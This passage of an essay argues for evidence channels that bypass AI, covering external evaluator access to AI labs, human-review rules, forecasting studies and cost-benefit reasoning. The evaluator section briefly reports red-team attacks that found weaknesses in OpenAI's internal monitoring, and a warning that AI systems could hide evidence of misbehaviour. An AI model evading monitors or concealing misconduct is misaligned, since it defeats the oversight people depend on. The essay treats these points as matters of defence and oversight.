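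A separate METR project, begun in August, shows what inside access can add. Anthropic's employees had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. It used internal data and interviews to estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

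Readers outside the company can't properly check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other developers speed up. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR much as the minister relies on her surveyor.

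METR has been willing to publish unwelcome conclusions. In May, METR (2026) found that a risk report by Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small staff survey. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

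OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. On 16 November it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

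Employees may be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three staff members for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. It told NPR that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the assessments.

Evaluators can also depend financially on the companies they evaluate. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It could lose both if a company decided to work with someone else. Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture, directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A government could weaken these ties by collecting a fee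 from every developer and assigning the evaluators itself.

Different instruments are harder to arrange, because evaluators mostly read records that the company's own systems produce. In October, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system during three weeks of attacks on it. METR also warned that month that AI systems could begin to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

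Evaluators also run short of time. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Evaluators who rely on the developer's own model to read transcripts may miss whatever it misses. They can limit this risk by reading a random sample themselves. If they read 300 transcripts and find no serious misconduct, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 1% of the transcripts. A set of 100,000 could still contain about 1,000 transcripts with serious misconduct, and the estimate assumes that nobody altered the transcripts first.

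### Rules that require a person

Few government rules from 2025 and 2026 seem to require evidence that has not passed through AI. Most require a person to review AI output or disclose the use of AI. Under a California law passed in October 2025, a police report written with AI must carry a notice, an officer must sign it after checking the facts, and the department must keep the first AI draft. The draft lets a defence lawyer see what the officer changed. But if officers read the AI's account before writing down what they remember, their evidence is no longer independent of the AI.

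The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has a stricter provision for systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but both may be looking at the same blurred picture.

A 2024 legal settlement in Detroit came closer to requiring an independent source of evidence. Facial recognition software had falsely matched Robert Williams to a thief on a security video. The police put his picture in a photo line-up and arrested him after a witness who had only watched the video picked him out. Under the settlement, the police need other reliable evidence connecting a person to the crime before they can put a facial recognition match in a photo line-up. For her most serious decisions, such as reopening a closed dam, a minister could likewise require at least one measurement that her advisor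 did not supply.

### When people make the answer worse

Keeping people involved can lower accuracy. In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and AI models to predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website. The projects were still raising money, so nobody could look up the answer. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons.

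The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, while the best of three trained investors managed about 60%. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship, the model scored 0.74 and the investor 0.45. Combining their rankings gave 0.67, which is worse than the model alone, a result Csaszar and colleagues call an "augmentation trap". Combining the two best models gave 0.77, though the improvement could be due to chance.

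The combined ranking of 346 managers scored only 0.19 overall, but its top five projects raised 85% as much as the true top five. The best investor's choices raised 50% as much. With only 30 projects, a single large success can change these figures a lot.

The result counts against asking people to second-guess a much better forecaster. Suppose the model is right 79% of the time when honest and always wrong when it lies. A decision-maker who cares only about being right should follow the model rather than the investor unless she thinks it lies more than about 24% of the time.

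But the experiment did not test an independent source of evidence, because the people read the same summaries as the models. They added a second opinion but no new evidence. A technician who lowers a tape into a pipe adds new evidence by reporting a number that the advisor didn't supply, even if the advisor understands dams better than she does. Instead of averaging that number with the advisor's estimate, the minister can treat a large disagreement between them as a reason to investigate.

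Human channels have other drawbacks. People are slower than AI, and they can take bribes or misread instruments. Human auditors certified the dam at Brumadinho as stable before it collapsed. In an emergency, waiting for a hand-collected sample could be more dangerous than trusting the AI.

### Losing the skill and polluting the source

A source of evidence that doesn't pass through AI can also deteriorate while everyone assumes it still works. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something other than AI use may explain part of the drop. If using AI did make the doctors worse at finding growths without it, a hospital that planned to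 rely on its doctors as a backup would have a weaker backup than it thought.

Other human sources may already contain AI text. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that between 33% and 46% of workers on a popular online job site used a language model for a summarising task. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI system that answered online surveys and passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch inattentive or automated respondents. A minister who pays for a survey of townspeople might receive the opinions of a model, perhaps the same one that advises her. Interviewing people at home costs far more but makes this contamination much harder.

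Csaszar's team had their three investors work under supervision and without technology. People who run a human-only source of evidence may increasingly need similar precautions, and should keep the original notes and readings so that others can see what was recorded before anyone summarised it.

### Which channels are worth the money

A rough calculation can help the minister decide whether to pay $200,000 a year for hand readings. Take these invented numbers: each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her advisor wrongly reports a failing dam as safe, a flood would cost $1 billion, and hand readings would expose half of such errors in time to prevent it. The readings would then save $500,000 a year on average, more than they cost. If the chance were only 1 in 10,000, they would save $50,000 and wouldn't be worth the price on these figures alone. Nobody knows this chance for a very capable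 advisor, which is a reason to pay for somewhat more checking than past failures would justify.

Sources of evidence that do not pass through AI are most worth keeping where one simple fact could stop a disaster and AI already handles every other way of learning that fact. Examples include paper ballots, letters sent directly to banks, a few water levels that people read by hand, and a core of official statistics that interviewers collect in person. Employing a second team to read the same AI summaries would cost more and add much less. Separate sources cannot help with decisions that have nothing to check against.

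A backup can be worth keeping even if it is much less accurate than the system it checks. In 2015, the US Naval Academy brought back about three hours of lessons in navigating by the stars, years after dropping them, partly because an enemy might interfere with satellite navigation. A sextant can only locate a ship to within a mile or two, but nobody can hack it. The minister's technicians would need regular practice too, so someone should measure the water by hand every month, even after years in which the tape measurements have matched the screen.
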